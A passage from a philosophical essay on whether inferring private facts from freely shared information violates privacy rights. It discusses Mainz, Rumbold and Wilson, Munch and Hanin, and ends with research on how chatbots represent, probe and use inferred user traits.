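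These replies don't address what happens when facts are combined. The pregnant dinner guest would not have minded anyone noticing any one of the three clues, but she might well have minded someone inferring her pregnancy from all three. *Nowhere to hide* (2023), a Stellenbosch University thesis, argues that merging data can violate privacy in this way, because it reveals new information about people from individually innocuous data.

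In Nozick's best-known example, a million people each pay an extra 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, and he ends up rich. Everyone who lost money agreed to part with it. The guest let people see what she ate and drank, but she had no part in the further step of putting the clues together. The parallel works only if that step is also unobjectionable, which Mainz's opponents deny. Nozick's theory gives no independent reason to think it is.

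Judging steps one at a time also raises a difficulty. Telephoning a former partner four hundred times is harassment, even if each call is just like the first, which was innocent. A defender of the parallel can say that the later calls were not innocent, given the earlier ones, but then whether a step is acceptable depends on what preceded it. This is a problem for Mainz's advice that data analysts may infer anything from a database if all the information in it was legitimately obtained. An analyst who checked each entry separately could miss that obtaining it was wrong given the earlier entries.

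Still, it is hard to identify anything the observer at the dinner table did wrong. Nobody thinks that, having seen the guest leave the cheese, she should have looked away before the guest refused the wine, or that she must avoid thinking about the two facts together. Ordinary noticing consists largely of combining harmless facts, and the permissive conclusion is secure in this case because people already accept that kind of thinking. Whether they should also accept the merging of databases remains to be argued.

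### Thoughts and stored scores

If Tom violated Smith's right by inferring that Smith's kidneys had failed, then merely having a thought could violate a right. Mainz, like many theorists, denies this. A person violates nobody's rights by having racist thoughts, though he may do so if he acts on them and discriminates.

The argument covers Tom and the sister, but when Tim's computer returns 85 per cent, the figure exists outside anyone's mind, and another person could read or copy it. The same would be true if Tom wrote "kidneys" next to Smith's name in a notebook, so the relevant distinction is between thoughts and records, whoever makes them. Lundgren (2026), in *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy*, argues that an action can violate the right to privacy if it substantially risks diminishing someone's privacy. On that view, saving Jones's score where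 Tim's colleagues were likely to find it might violate Jones's right, even if Tim's thinking about it did not.

Mainz says that his case for the principle doesn't depend on the argument about thoughts, because Tim makes no inference in his mind but only reads the output and forms a belief. So a reader who thinks that thoughts can violate rights should merely limit the principle to cases like Tim's. Oddly, and contrary to the usual complaint about AI, such a reader would have to say that Tom may have wronged Smith by thinking, while Tim did not wrong Jones because he had a machine make the inference.

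The result is hard to accept because Tim takes more deliberate steps than Tom, training a model and asking it about his neighbour. Thomson's point about simply knowing something doesn't cover Tim, because running a model is an act of finding out. Munch's symmetry thesis treats a sufficiently strong prediction as morally similar to looking. Mainz could reply that looking is often permissible, and that Tim used only what Jones had told him and what was public. But this reply depends on Tim's steps being legitimate, and appealing to the freedom to think what one likes doesn't strengthen it.

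### Beliefs that nobody chose

People sometimes cannot help forming a belief once they have the evidence, and sometimes they know this in advance. Mainz uses this against Rumbold and Wilson's view that inferring can itself infringe a right. Suppose Tim had learned how trucks relate to voting long before Jones moved in, and knew he would infer how Jones votes as soon as he saw what Jones drove. On their view, Tim would seem to have some duty to look away when Jones came home, and to cover his ears when Jones began to talk about the truck, even though Jones wants to talk about it. If Tim lacked only the skill in reasoning to draw the conclusion, he would seem to have some duty not to take an introductory logic course.

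This is a good argument against a general duty among neighbours not to infer. It is less effective against a duty not to make an effort to infer, since Simmel's man who studies blushes could stop studying them. It doesn't help Tim at all in the original example, because he chose to train the model and to ask it about Jones. A company that decides not to predict its customers' politics gives up much less than a man who has to avoid his neighbour's driveway. A chatbot that reads a question about late rent is a harder case, because it is less clear whether it could answer well without drawing the conclusion.

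This consideration supports treating perceptive people more leniently than those who deliberately run predictive software. It doesn't show that the software violates a right, but it doesn't reliably support applying one rule to both.

### Facts requested for a hidden purpose

Suppose Tom had asked Smith about his treatment because he knew what he could infer from the answer, and knew that Smith did not realise this and would have preferred Tom not to find out. Mainz suggests in a footnote that Tom may then have obtained his information illegitimately, by deceiving Smith, in which case the Inference Principle does not apply.

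That seems right about Tom, but it is a large concession. Tom need not have said anything false, since he could simply have asked a friendly question and kept quiet about his reason. If that counts as deception, so does a quiz about favourite films that a company has designed to estimate people's politics. Tim's position would also change if he had asked Jones about the truck in order to run the model, even though the truck, the model and the prediction would be the same. A chatbot's question about whether a user cooks at lunchtime would be innocent if the answer helped to choose a recipe, but not if the company had added the question to identify people without jobs.

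Mainz notes in another footnote that many people now know that companies make inferences from what they share online, and that people should sometimes have been more careful. But a person can know that a company makes inferences about its users without knowing that it will infer a particular fact. Solow-Niederman thinks machine learning makes such ignorance unavoidable. It therefore matters how much a user must know before the collection counts as legitimate, but Mainz deliberately takes no position on what legitimate collection requires. Under a lenient standard, the principle would permit most commercial profiling, while under a strict one it might permit little beyond the cases of Tom, Tim and the sister.

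### What the principle leaves open

If someone steals Smith's medical records and infers a further fact from them, the theft was wrong, but the Inference Principle doesn't settle whether the inference was a second violation. It implies only that if an inference violates privacy, something was wrong with how the reasoner got the premises. Mainz allows that, in his social-network example, Facebook may have improperly learned about the friendships of someone who never joined, by encouraging its users to import contacts from their phones without asking those people.

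He also accepts that people could object to how Facebook uses its conclusions. It might use them for political advertising that manipulates voters, or its algorithms might send false stories to the people most likely to believe them.

A person can lose privacy without anyone violating his right to it. After Tim's query, somebody knows more about Jones than before, and Mainz accepts that inferences can diminish privacy in this descriptive sense. Hernández (2025) defends a similar distinction between descriptive privacy and the right to privacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can be insensitive to someone's privacy interests without violating a right. A man who feels exposed by a chatbot's guess may therefore be correct that he has lost some privacy, but this alone would not refute the principle.

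### What one person's disclosures reveal about another

In every case so far except the Facebook one, the person has supplied at least some of the evidence himself. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, consider what people reveal about others when they talk about themselves. Peter orders a genetic test, learns that he is predisposed to a heart disease and posts this online. His identical twin Carl took a similar test years ago and told nobody, because the result would also reveal Peter's predisposition. Now anyone who knows they are twins can infer that Carl has the predisposition too, and Carl accuses Peter of violating his privacy.

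A privacy dependency exists when one person's disclosure lets others infer something personal about someone else. Machine learning creates many more of these dependencies because it can pool data from huge numbers of people. Tim could infer something about Jones's vote from Jones's truck only because other drivers' data had established the correlation.

Munch and Mainz argue that people generally do not violate others' right to privacy by sharing facts about themselves, because a duty should depend on facts that the person who bears it can find out. They imagine Miles, who tells a friend he is worried about his brother's odd behaviour but carefully avoids mentioning his brother's health. The friend has been reading medical journals and infers a lot about the brother's health. Miles couldn't have known this would happen, so it would be unfair to hold him responsible. If he had kept quiet to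 be safe, he might have given up a useful conversation for nothing. Peter's situation is unusual because it is common knowledge that one twin's genes reveal the other's, which gives Carl's complaint some force.

Munch and Mainz apply the same reasoning to waiver. In one example, Milton tells his friend Miriam where he spent his holiday, and she infers several things he would rather have kept to himself. He had no way of knowing what she could work out, so it would be unfair to treat him as having permitted all of it. They conclude that a person who shares a fact waives his right over that fact only.

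This fits badly with the claim in Mainz's earlier article that a waiver extends to whatever others infer. The Inference Principle can still hold after the change, but only if Milton had no right against Miriam's inferring, so that she never needed a waiver. Munch and Mainz leave open whether there are such rights. The permissive view then depends much more on something like Thomson's claim that nobody has a right over a fact as such than on anything Smith, Jones or Milton agreed to.

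Munch and Mainz excuse Miles because he didn't know what his friend could infer. That excuse also doesn't cover a company that trains a model to predict illness from ordinary posts, since the company knows what it is looking for. They accept that those who routinely exploit privacy dependencies may sometimes have a duty not to, even when the people who supplied the information did nothing wrong.

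## The view that inferring can wrong someone, whoever does it

Another way to treat the sister and the chatbot alike is to restrict both. Anyone who rejects claim (a) thinks that the sister may wrong her brother just by working out that he has lost his job, and so can easily explain how a chatbot might wrong him in the same way. It is harder to explain why hardly anyone complains when people draw conclusions like hers every day. Rumbold and Wilson defend this position, starting from what it takes to give up a right.

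### Nobody waives a right by accident

Thomson holds that the man who absentmindedly leaves his picture in view has waived his right that others not look at it. Rumbold and Wilson object that people waive rights only on purpose. A homeowner who gives a neighbour a key so that he can water the garden hasn't given him permission to swim in the pool, even if the key also lets him reach it.

Carelessness can still make a duty impossible to fulfil, and Rumbold and Wilson call such a duty "defunct". A visitor who cannot help seeing the picture has no duty not to see it, but she still has a duty not to describe it to other people, because she can avoid doing that. A waiver would have released her from both duties. They say much the same about a couple who have a loud and very personal argument without realising that the man next door is at home. He can't help hearing that they are arguing, but he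 shouldn't listen for the details. They also think that nobody should read a salacious email that a stranger has sent them by mistake. They find this case easy because the sender never agreed to let this person read it, though other commentators find it puzzling.

Their argument about inference applies the same idea:

1. People have a right to privacy over certain facts about themselves.
2. They keep that right unless they waive it, which they can do only on purpose.
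3. A person who discloses one fact on purpose may have no intention of disclosing a second fact that others could infer from it.
4. She therefore keeps her right over the second fact, and anyone who sets out to infer it infringes that right.

Thomson would reject the first step, because she thought that nobody has a right over a fact as such. Rumbold and Wilson can't answer her by analysing waiver, which explains only how people lose rights they already have. They base the first step on the philosopher Andrei Marmor's 2015 account of privacy, though they say their argument would fit other accounts too. Marmor argued that the right to privacy protects people's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves to others. That control lets a man show one side of himself to his employer and another to his sister. It need only be reasonable, because people can't fully control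 what others make of them and shouldn't have too much control over it.

Marmor agreed with Thomson that whether someone violates privacy depends mostly on how they obtained the information. Rumbold and Wilson in effect count deliberate inference as a way of obtaining it. If the brother has an interest in choosing who sees him as unemployed, a clever deduction can frustrate that interest as thoroughly as opening a letter would.

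### Annabel and Sherlock Holmes

Annabel, an actress with a rare genetic disorder, wants to keep her illness private. As part of a campaign encouraging people to donate their genetic code to research, she posts her genome online under her name. She doesn't realise that a specialist could find the disorder in it. A researcher called Brian finds it and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think that he violates her right to privacy, even though she meant to publish everything he read.

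Many readers will agree, but perhaps only because of the newspapers. The Sherlock Holmes version is a better test because he need not tell anyone. He meets Annabel at a party, listens to her stories and works out in his head what is wrong with her. Rumbold and Wilson accept that he infringes her right if he makes any effort to deduce it.

They know this sounds severe, and they add more ordinary cases. Someone notices a colleague's new clothes and cheerful manner and concludes that he is in a new relationship. A friend who claims to have spent the summer training as a cordon bleu chef serves a coq au vin, and one mouthful shows that he did not. They are "ready to bite the bullet" and call the inference an infringement when the observer knows that the other person is trying to keep the fact private.

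They then soften the verdict, saying that the dinner guest's duty not to find out lapses because she can't taste the dish without realizing that the chef is lying. They allow that a duty may also lapse when fulfilling it is possible but unreasonably burdensome, and admit that it is unclear how much trouble is too much.

They also exempt judgements of character. Other people decide whether a man is wise, modest or honest, so he has no right that they not do so. The guest may therefore conclude that her friend is a liar. But where he really spent the summer is part of his history, and his right can cover her working that out.

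Rumbold and Wilson also restrict the duty to facts that the observer has reason to think were once private and that the person would want to keep private. If people had to avoid inferring anything that someone might conceivably want to hide, they could hardly analyse public information at all. Brian may work out Annabel's eye colour from her genome and tell whomever he likes, but he should have known that she would want to keep a disease private.

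Finally, they think a good enough reason can justify an infringement, as with the sister whose discovery helps the family support her brother. They add that the justification may be limited. A detective hunting a murderer may uncover some of a suspect's secrets and share them with certain colleagues, but he isn't therefore entitled to uncover all of them or to tell the public.

### Samaritans Radar and the worried follower

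Rumbold and Wilson developed their view with Samaritans Radar in mind. The app emailed subscribers an alert whenever it found trigger words or phrases. About 3,000 people had activated it by 4 November 2014, three days before its suspension. Responsible Data's *Reflection Stories 2, Communication* quotes Sophie Borromeo, the charity's director of communications, defending the app at the time. She said that only subscribers saw the alerts, that they "would have sight of the information anyway", and that Radar merely gave people a second chance to see a friend's call for help.

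Suppose a woman sees a few bleak posts from an old colleague and it strikes her that he may be suicidal. On Rumbold and Wilson's account she has done nothing wrong, since she couldn't help having the thought. If she then reads back through a month of his posts to check, she is trying to learn something he may want to keep private. That is an infringement, though presumably a justified one, because she might save his life.

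The charity could also say that it was trying to save lives, but it had commissioned software to look for distress, so it couldn't say that the conclusion had simply occurred to it. It also had less reason to expect a good result from each alert, since it didn't know whether the subscriber was a worried friend or a vindictive former partner. The first difference is about how the inference was made, while the second is about who was told and would matter just as much if the app had repeated an explicit confession.

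Rumbold and Wilson conclude that analysing tweets to detect suicidal thoughts violates privacy, because most people treat such thoughts as private. They also advised a project to predict from tweets whether people have seasonal flu, and they are more relaxed about it because flu carries no stigma and people who tweet about their runny noses evidently don't mind others knowing.

Tweets about despair are harder to classify than this suggests. Some people write them hoping that somebody will notice. Rumbold and Wilson imagine someone who leaves a diary of suicidal thoughts where a loved one can find it, partly by accident and partly hoping it will be found, and they concede that it may be indeterminate whether the disclosure was intentional. Someone who tweets with similarly mixed intentions may have waived his right against his friends without waiving it against everyone who follows him.

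The public reaction to Radar also gives their theory only modest support, because one could share all the critics' objections and still think that inferring distress from a public tweet wrongs nobody. Samaritans later explained that critics had objected to the lack of notice and consent. They had also feared that people would censor their tweets, which would make Twitter less safe for those seeking support there, and that bullies might use the app. The charity apologised and deleted the data. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the charity had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, according to a blog post, Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015).

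### X-raying a safe and predicting what is in it

Rumbold and Wilson rely heavily on intuitions about when someone has waived a right. Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, argues for a similar conclusion by comparing inference with something most people already condemn. Suppose one person X-rays a man's private safe and sees what he keeps there. Another learns the same thing with predictive software, using only facts about the man that anyone can observe. According to Munch's symmetry thesis, there need be no moral difference between them if their evidence is about equally strong.

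One might reply that the X-ray is evidence about this particular safe, while the prediction relies on what is true of most people who resemble the safe's owner. The prediction has the form "Most Fs are Gs, this is an F, so this is probably a G". Munch grants that the difference matters to epistemologists. Seeing something can justify believing it outright, but it is less clear that statistics about other people ever can, even when they support a high degree of confidence.

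He asks whether this affects people's reasons for objecting to a loss of privacy. One of those reasons is fear of what others might do with the information. For a man who wants to harass gay people, a strong prediction that his neighbour is gay is reason enough to start, and research on discrimination shows that people often act on much weaker evidence. If the X-ray is objectionable because it exposes its victim to that danger, the prediction can be objectionable for the same reason.

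Another objection is that there is something especially bad about being seen. In one case, a hidden camera shows a man in his bathroom, slightly blurred by steam. In another, an algorithm predicts from mundane facts exactly what he is doing there. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, at about 85 per cent, but most people would still rather be the victim of the algorithm. Munch thinks they mind the picture itself, whatever the evidence behind it. If the algorithm turned its prediction into a realistic fake video, it would seem no better than the camera. A newspaper that described a photograph of a celebrity on the toilet would expose him less than one that printed it, though both relied on the same photograph.

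This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an inference is too indirect to violate privacy. It doesn't settle whether inferences from freely given facts violate privacy, because that depends on why X-raying the safe was wrong. For Thomson, it was wrong because it used a man's property in a way he had a right to exclude, and the software doesn't touch his property. She could agree with everything Munch says about evidence and still reject the symmetry. For Marmor, the man loses control over what he shows to others whether someone X-rays the safe or uses the software. Munch doesn't choose among such accounts or list which predictions are wrongful. He claims that several influential accounts give no principled reason to exempt predictions in general.

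The condition about equal strength also excludes much everyday guesswork. An observer who thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that the dinner guest is pregnant is in a very different position from someone who has secretly read her test result.

### Beliefs that wrong people

So far the supposed wrong has been finding something out. Munch also defends doxastic duties, or duties about what to believe, arguing that the considerations behind privacy rights can require people to suspend judgement about others' private affairs. Holmes would then have a duty to leave the question of Annabel's health open after hearing her stories, even if he had enough evidence to answer it.

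This contradicts Thomson's claim that nobody violates a right simply by knowing something. Munch admits that his argument depends on controversial claims in epistemology, including that people have enough direct control over their beliefs to be able to comply with the duty. He allows that a follower of Thomson might welcome the argument because it shows how much one has to accept to disagree with her. He also replies to those who would not call failing to comply a violation of privacy, saying that it may still be a wrong of some other kind.

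Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder have defended the more general idea that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, which they call doxastic wronging. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2021) restates three hallmarks of it that they proposed in 2019: the wrong is directed at a particular person, the belief itself wrongs that person regardless of what anyone later does because of it, and it does so because of its content. In her example, from the television series *Grace and Frankie*, Grace disparages her two daughters in an interview and offers to apologise for what she said. Her daughter Mallory answers that what hurt was that Grace actually believed it.

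Grace's beliefs belittle her daughters, but the sister at the family meal believes something true about her brother, thinks no less of him for it and is worried about him. If her belief wrongs him, it can't be because the belief belittles him.

Basu does suggest that true beliefs might wrong people by violating their privacy. She considers doxing, in which somebody publishes a person's private details online. A stranger who later searches for the victim's name and learns those details may add to the violation. But Basu says she is not confident that true beliefs can be wrongful in this way. Her example also depends on details that someone else exposed without permission, so it doesn't show that people can wrong each other by inferring things from facts freely given. A supporter of Mainz's Inference Principle could condemn the stranger too.

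The more recent *Analogous Wrongs* (Schneider 2024) compares privacy violations with direct discrimination and suggests that a privacy violation is a state of belief or knowledge that rests on illicit reasons. On this view, two people could hold the same true belief about Annabel, yet only one of them would wrong her. This would avoid condemning everyone who knows an intimate fact, but only if we could identify the illicit reasons without first deciding which inferences are wrong.

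### Losing a right through carelessness

Even if nobody can waive a right by accident, people might still forfeit one by accident, as an abusive parent forfeits the right to care for a child. Hanin (2022), in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, argues that people do lose rights this way, and thinks that Thomson was describing forfeiture when she wrote about waiving rights unintentionally.

On his account, a person negligently forfeits a right to privacy if three conditions hold:

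- She should have been aware of a somewhat substantial risk that others would learn what she wanted to keep private.
- She failed to take reasonable precautions.
- Others would bear an undue burden if they had to act as though she still had the right.

A person's forfeiture is reckless if she actually knew of the risk and ignored it. Without the third condition, people would be punished under the account for taking chances with their own interests, which they are generally free to do. Hanin is concerned with fairness to everyone else. If a couple quarrel loudly at an open window above a busy street, he doesn't see why passers-by should have to block their ears, or work out whether the couple mind being heard, when the couple could have shut the window.

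Hanin thinks that Annabel probably forfeits her right to privacy over the disorder by posting her genome. She might have kept it if she had added a note claiming privacy over any disorder people could infer, because readers would then have known her wishes and could easily have respected them. Rumbold and Wilson had compared her to someone who absentmindedly leaves his keys in his car but plainly still owns it. Hanin replies that property may be harder to forfeit than privacy. People need stable rules about who owns what, and a duty to respect privacy can interfere with a person's own mind in a way that a duty not to take a car doesn't, so he says that a duty to refrain from private trains of thought "goes too far".

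He also thinks that Rumbold and Wilson give some people too little protection. In one of their examples, an English villager passes around a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair down. She considers the photograph highly private, but he knows nothing of her religion. Their account implies that he doesn't violate her rights, because he had no reason to think she would mind, although they say that people should consider whether someone belongs to a minority with different norms. Hanin answers that even careful people will guess wrong more often about minorities, so the rule protects people with unusual wishes the least. He would say that the villager violated her right but isn't to blame, and perhaps owes her an apology.

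Hanin thinks that people who make facts public can keep a right over what others infer from those facts, especially when the inference is sensitive and hard to predict, and he broadly agrees with the criticism of Radar. By his tests, Annabel would probably keep her right at the party, because she could hardly have foreseen what Holmes would make of her anecdotes, and refusing to tell stories at parties would be an onerous precaution. Forfeiture therefore excuses Brian's inference but not Holmes's. If Holmes is innocent, it must be because people are free to think, not because Annabel was careless.

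The brother should also expect his sister to notice that he knows what is on television on Tuesday afternoons, but he has much less reason to expect software to infer from a request for a hot lunch that he is unemployed. Even if he learned of the risk, he wouldn't necessarily forfeit his right by continuing to use the software. In Hanin's example, a customer keeps her right when she signs up with an electricity company that sells detailed records of her usage, because she needs electricity and has nowhere else to buy it. The brother's excuse is weaker because he could use a cookbook, but it gets stronger as such software becomes harder to avoid.

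### Does the view condemn ordinary noticing?

Rumbold and Wilson's view would be hard to take seriously if it condemned everyone who notices that a friend is unhappy. They can answer most of this objection without appealing to how many people someone draws inferences about or how she intends to use her conclusions. Most noticing is effortless and unavoidable. Much of the rest concerns character, or facts that nobody is hiding.

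That leaves deliberate inference about things people would rather keep to themselves. Suppose a man eating alone in a hotel passes the time by working out whether the couple at the next table are having an affair. He tells no one and never sees them again. Rumbold and Wilson's view implies that he infringes the couple's rights. This is a little surprising but not absurd, and Simmel would have agreed.

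They could also point to the value people place on restraint. In a footnote they cite the writer Jane Jacobs, who described a New York delicatessen owner called Joe Cornacchia. His customers left their keys with him for visitors to collect, and they trusted him partly because he considered it none of his business whom they let into their homes. Someone who tried to work out which visitors were lovers would have been a worse person to leave the keys with. But this shows only that discretion is a virtue. Hanin distinguishes between falling short of a virtue, which is open to criticism, and violating a right, which also creates a duty to make amends. The hotel guest seems to have no such duty.

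Deliberate inference between people who are close is harder for the view to handle. If the sister notices her brother's odd mood and spends the whole meal trying to work out what is wrong, many people would think better of her than if she had ignored it. On Rumbold and Wilson's account, she is doing the same kind of thing as Holmes, and if she is justified, it is because she wants to help. They therefore need to appeal to her purpose to distinguish her from a nosy neighbour who makes the same effort.

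They might try to avoid this by citing Marmor's qualification that people are entitled only to a reasonable measure of control. A man whose sister sees through him still controls how he appears to nearly everyone else, so perhaps she hasn't infringed his right. But this defence makes scale matter, because whether an inference infringes a right then depends on how many others can make it too.

So the defenders can explain why involuntary noticing is innocent, but they can't explain why affectionate curiosity is innocent without considering its purpose or scale. They could deny that it is innocent and say that caring relatives commit small, justified infringements all the time. Appealing to purpose seems better. They give up little by doing so, because purposes can differ between two sisters or two companies, as well as between a sister and a company. But then the inference alone seldom settles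 whether somebody acted wrongly overall.

### The same wrong with fewer excuses

If this view is right, a machine's inference is wrong for the same reason Holmes's is. The person didn't choose to reveal the fact, and whoever set out to infer it had reason to think that person would want to keep it private. This view doesn't need a separate theory of machine wrongdoing. We blame people less for such inferences because they more often have an excuse.

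A company that trains a model to predict which customers are pregnant can't compare itself with the guest who tasted the coq au vin, because it chose the question, collected the examples and ran the model. It also can't easily claim not to know what its customers want, since it is common knowledge that people like to decide whom to tell about a pregnancy. Rumbold and Wilson advise data analysts not to appropriate or disclose anything they have reason to think the person wished to keep private. Following that advice would rule out much commercial profiling, including profiling based entirely on public posts.

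A chatbot that infers a man is unemployed while answering his question about lunch has a better claim to the guest's excuse, if it could not have answered well without drawing that conclusion. Even then, the excuse would cover only the inference. A duty lapses only to the extent that it is impossible to fulfill, so the company would still have a duty not to pass the conclusion on. If the man asked the chatbot what his messages revealed about him, he would have waived his right not to have it find out, as a patient does with a doctor.

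Marmor's account fits Holmes better than it fits the chatbot in one respect. It concerns how people present themselves to others, and Hanin doubts that it can explain violations in which only machines obtain the information. Once Holmes works out Annabel's illness, one more person sees her as ill, but if nobody reads the conversation in which a chatbot works out that a man has no job, it is less clear that anyone sees him differently.

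## Whether a machine that infers a fact has learned it, and whether it could refrain

When the man asks a chatbot about cheap dinners and late rent, perhaps no human ever reads the conversation. The chatbot's guess that he is out of work might be less serious than his sister's, because hers means that another person knows, while the chatbot's leaves the fact, at most, in a computer. The chatbot's guess might also be less serious if it couldn't help making it, since people aren't to blame for what they can't help noticing. But a company can change its software in ways that nobody can change a sister, so the company may have less of an excuse.

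### Whether somebody has to know

In December 2005, Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, wrote an article in *The Washington Post* defending computer searches of personal data. Newspapers had just reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting Americans' communications without warrants. Posner argued that a computer sifting through data invades nobody's privacy, because a computer isn't a sentient being. He added that the sifting protects privacy, since it keeps intelligence officers from reading most of the data.

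The second point is plausible, because if a filter passes on ten messages out of a million, officers read only ten. The first depends on what counts as losing privacy. Several philosophers hold that people lose it only when someone else comes to know or believe something about them.

In David Matheson's version, as Munch and Mainz restate it in *To Believe, or Not to Believe* (2023), a person has privacy about a fact in relation to somebody else if and only if that other person doesn't know it. *The Epistemology of Privacy* (Hernández, 2025) reports that Martijn Blaauw analyses privacy as a relation between a person, some personal information about him and the individuals who might get at it. The brother can therefore lose privacy about his job in relation to his sister but keep it in relation to his mother. Blaauw and Don Fallis are among those who think that such losses come in degrees,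 so he may lose more if his sister knows what his job is than if she merely has good reason to believe it. Fallis also doubts that belief is always necessary for a loss of privacy. If Sam hears that Norm has a tattoo on his backside but doesn't believe it, Norm still seems to have lost some privacy.

Munch and Mainz think these accounts leave something out. In one of their cases, a drunk man X-rays a woman's safe and sees a nude photograph of her. He knows that he tends to hallucinate when drunk, so he dismisses what he sees and forms no belief about her, but she has surely lost privacy. On their hybrid view, a person has privacy about something only if nobody else has a warranted belief about it and nobody perceives it. On this view, someone who infers a fact from good evidence also ends the person's privacy about it, because she has a warranted belief even if she never perceived the fact.

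Contrary to the usual complaint, these accounts imply that the sister diminishes her brother's privacy and the chatbot does not, provided only people can believe or perceive in the relevant sense. Kevin Macnish defends that condition, arguing that a loss of privacy requires someone to understand the information, which computers can't do. Munch and Mainz aren't sure he is right about computers, but they give an example that supports his claim about understanding. If a man opens a diary in a language he can't read, he sees the marks on the page, but the diarist's secrets stay private. Munch and Mainz leave open whether a machine could have something close enough to human belief or perception to diminish privacy.

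Even if Posner is right about privacy, he may be wrong about the right to privacy. The NSA's PRISM programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, collected huge amounts of internet and telephone data, most of which nobody looked at. Macnish concludes that the NSA mostly didn't violate privacy rights, though it may have acted wrongly in other ways. Munch accepts that collecting data nobody reads doesn't reduce anyone's privacy, but thinks it might still violate the right to privacy.

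Munch considers two other ways to reach that conclusion. One is Lundgren's appeal to risk. Munch answers with the case of Shoshana, who reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she was never likely to learn anything true from it. She seems to violate Linda's right even though the risk was negligible. The other is Carissa Véliz's view that people have a right to robust privacy, which someone violates by getting into a position to invade their privacy, intending to do so. Munch replies that, on this view, Sophia would violate Miranda's right by buying an X-ray device to spy on her, even if she never switched it on. He argues instead that violations consist in inquiry, which can begin long before anyone learns anything.

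On Munch's account, a company that runs software over its customers' messages to find those who have lost their jobs is inquiring, even if the results go straight to another program. Munch notes that groups can inquire as well as individuals. A chatbot that answers a question about lunch is a harder case, because nobody at the company wanted to know whether this man has a job. Munch allows for careless violations, in which someone who doesn't want an answer takes steps that would ordinarily be part of an inquiry. A company that released a chatbot without checking what it infers might be careless in this way. But he offers inquiry only as a necessary condition, so his account can't settle whether the company violates a right.

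### Acting on what nobody has read

Posner's filter selected what officers would read. A chatbot replies to its user directly, and its replies can depend on what it has inferred. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a way to change how an open language model represented its user's social and economic position. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers changed its representation of the user's status to low, it replied that there were no direct flights.

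Nobody learned anything about the user's income in this experiment. A real user would have received false information because of what the system took him to be, and he wouldn't be consoled that no human knew. A follower of Posner could reply that this is a complaint about bad service or discrimination, not privacy. That seems correct, but it makes the argument much less reassuring, because the argument then covers only systems whose conclusions affect no one.

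A system's behaviour can also reveal information that nobody has read. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) considers assistants that keep a hidden user model, meaning the information they retain about a person to guide later decisions. This information affects what the assistant says and does, so an observer can infer it from the assistant's behaviour. If the man's mother borrowed his laptop and saw the assistant suggest free weekday outings, she might guess what his sister guessed. He would then lose privacy on every account above.

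One can also ask whether the machine has a belief without deciding whether it is conscious. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes asking a model many different questions about the same case and checking whether a single hidden number explains all the answers. For example, one could ask how likely it is that the man has a job, what he should budget for food, and whether he should look into state benefits. If one number predicted all three answers, the model would be acting as if it had a belief about his job. Someone who thinks that beliefs are whatever explains behaviour in this way could then say that the man has lost privacy to the machine. It is less clear why he should mind, except for what the machine might do or tell people.

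### What a probe can read

Whether a chatbot could avoid inferring such things depends partly on what happens inside it. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces the next word. To find out whether the activations carry information about a trait, researchers train a second, much simpler program on them, called a probe. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score *s*, and turns the score into a probability:

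*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A score of 0 gives 50 per cent and a score of 3 gives about 95 per cent. The researchers choose the weights using conversations in which they already know the user's trait, then test the probe on other conversations.

Chen and colleagues did this for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a version of Meta's Llama 2. They lacked enough real conversations with labelled users, so they had language models play the users in 13,900 artificial conversations. They added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, and probed the activations at that point. The best probes were right in 94 to 98 per cent of test conversations. But the language models had been told to produce conversations that reflected the trait, so the clues may have been more obvious than in real conversations.

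They then showed 19 volunteers a dashboard with the probes' readings as they chatted. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. The income reading couldn't be checked because they didn't ask participants about income. Eight participants were surprised that a user model existed or that it was so accurate. But a system that always guessed "adult, college-educated woman" would have averaged about 86 per cent, because all 19 had degrees, 11 were women and 17 were between 18 and 34 (assuming the other two were under 65).

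Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information can be extracted from the model's activations. The man's questions contain clues about his job, so the activations computed from them presumably do too. The researchers supply the categories and the probe does the final sorting, so the inference may happen in the probe rather than in the model. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model uses the trait, or that it would distinguish people by that trait without a probe.

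Changing the activations is a better test of whether the model uses the information. Chen and colleagues shifted them in the direction associated with, for example, high or low status, and asked the model 30 questions for each trait. Another language model, GPT-4, correctly identified the direction of the shift from the replies in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. The model can evidently use such information when researchers strengthen it, but the test doesn't show how much the information affects the model's replies in ordinary conversations.

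Later studies suggest that probes trained on obvious clues do badly elsewhere. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on messages that stated or strongly hinted at a trait. These probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar messages, but only about 0.4 on a mix of real conversations and adversarial prompts (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards). Probes trained on the same kind of mix scored about 0.7. Both sets of probes were scored against the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so a high score means that a probe has detected the model's inference, which may be wrong.

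*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) compared models' guesses with what real users had reported about themselves. Probes did better than chance, but still poorly. The researchers also asked a more powerful model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven traits from a single conversation. It did better than always naming the most common group for only two traits, gender and English proficiency. A model can thus have a fairly definite but inaccurate picture of its user. On Hernández's account, a false belief doesn't reduce anyone's privacy, because a loss of privacy requires a belief that is true and has some justification or other merit. But a model that takes a man for a woman may still give him answers meant for a woman, and one of the dashboard's users kept receiving suggestions for dresses.

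### Representation, use, statement and storage

A trait can figure in a chatbot's dealings with someone at four stages, and a system can reach one stage without reaching the next. The model's activations may represent the trait, so that a probe could read it. The model may then use the trait to shape a reply, the reply may state it, and the system may store it for later conversations.
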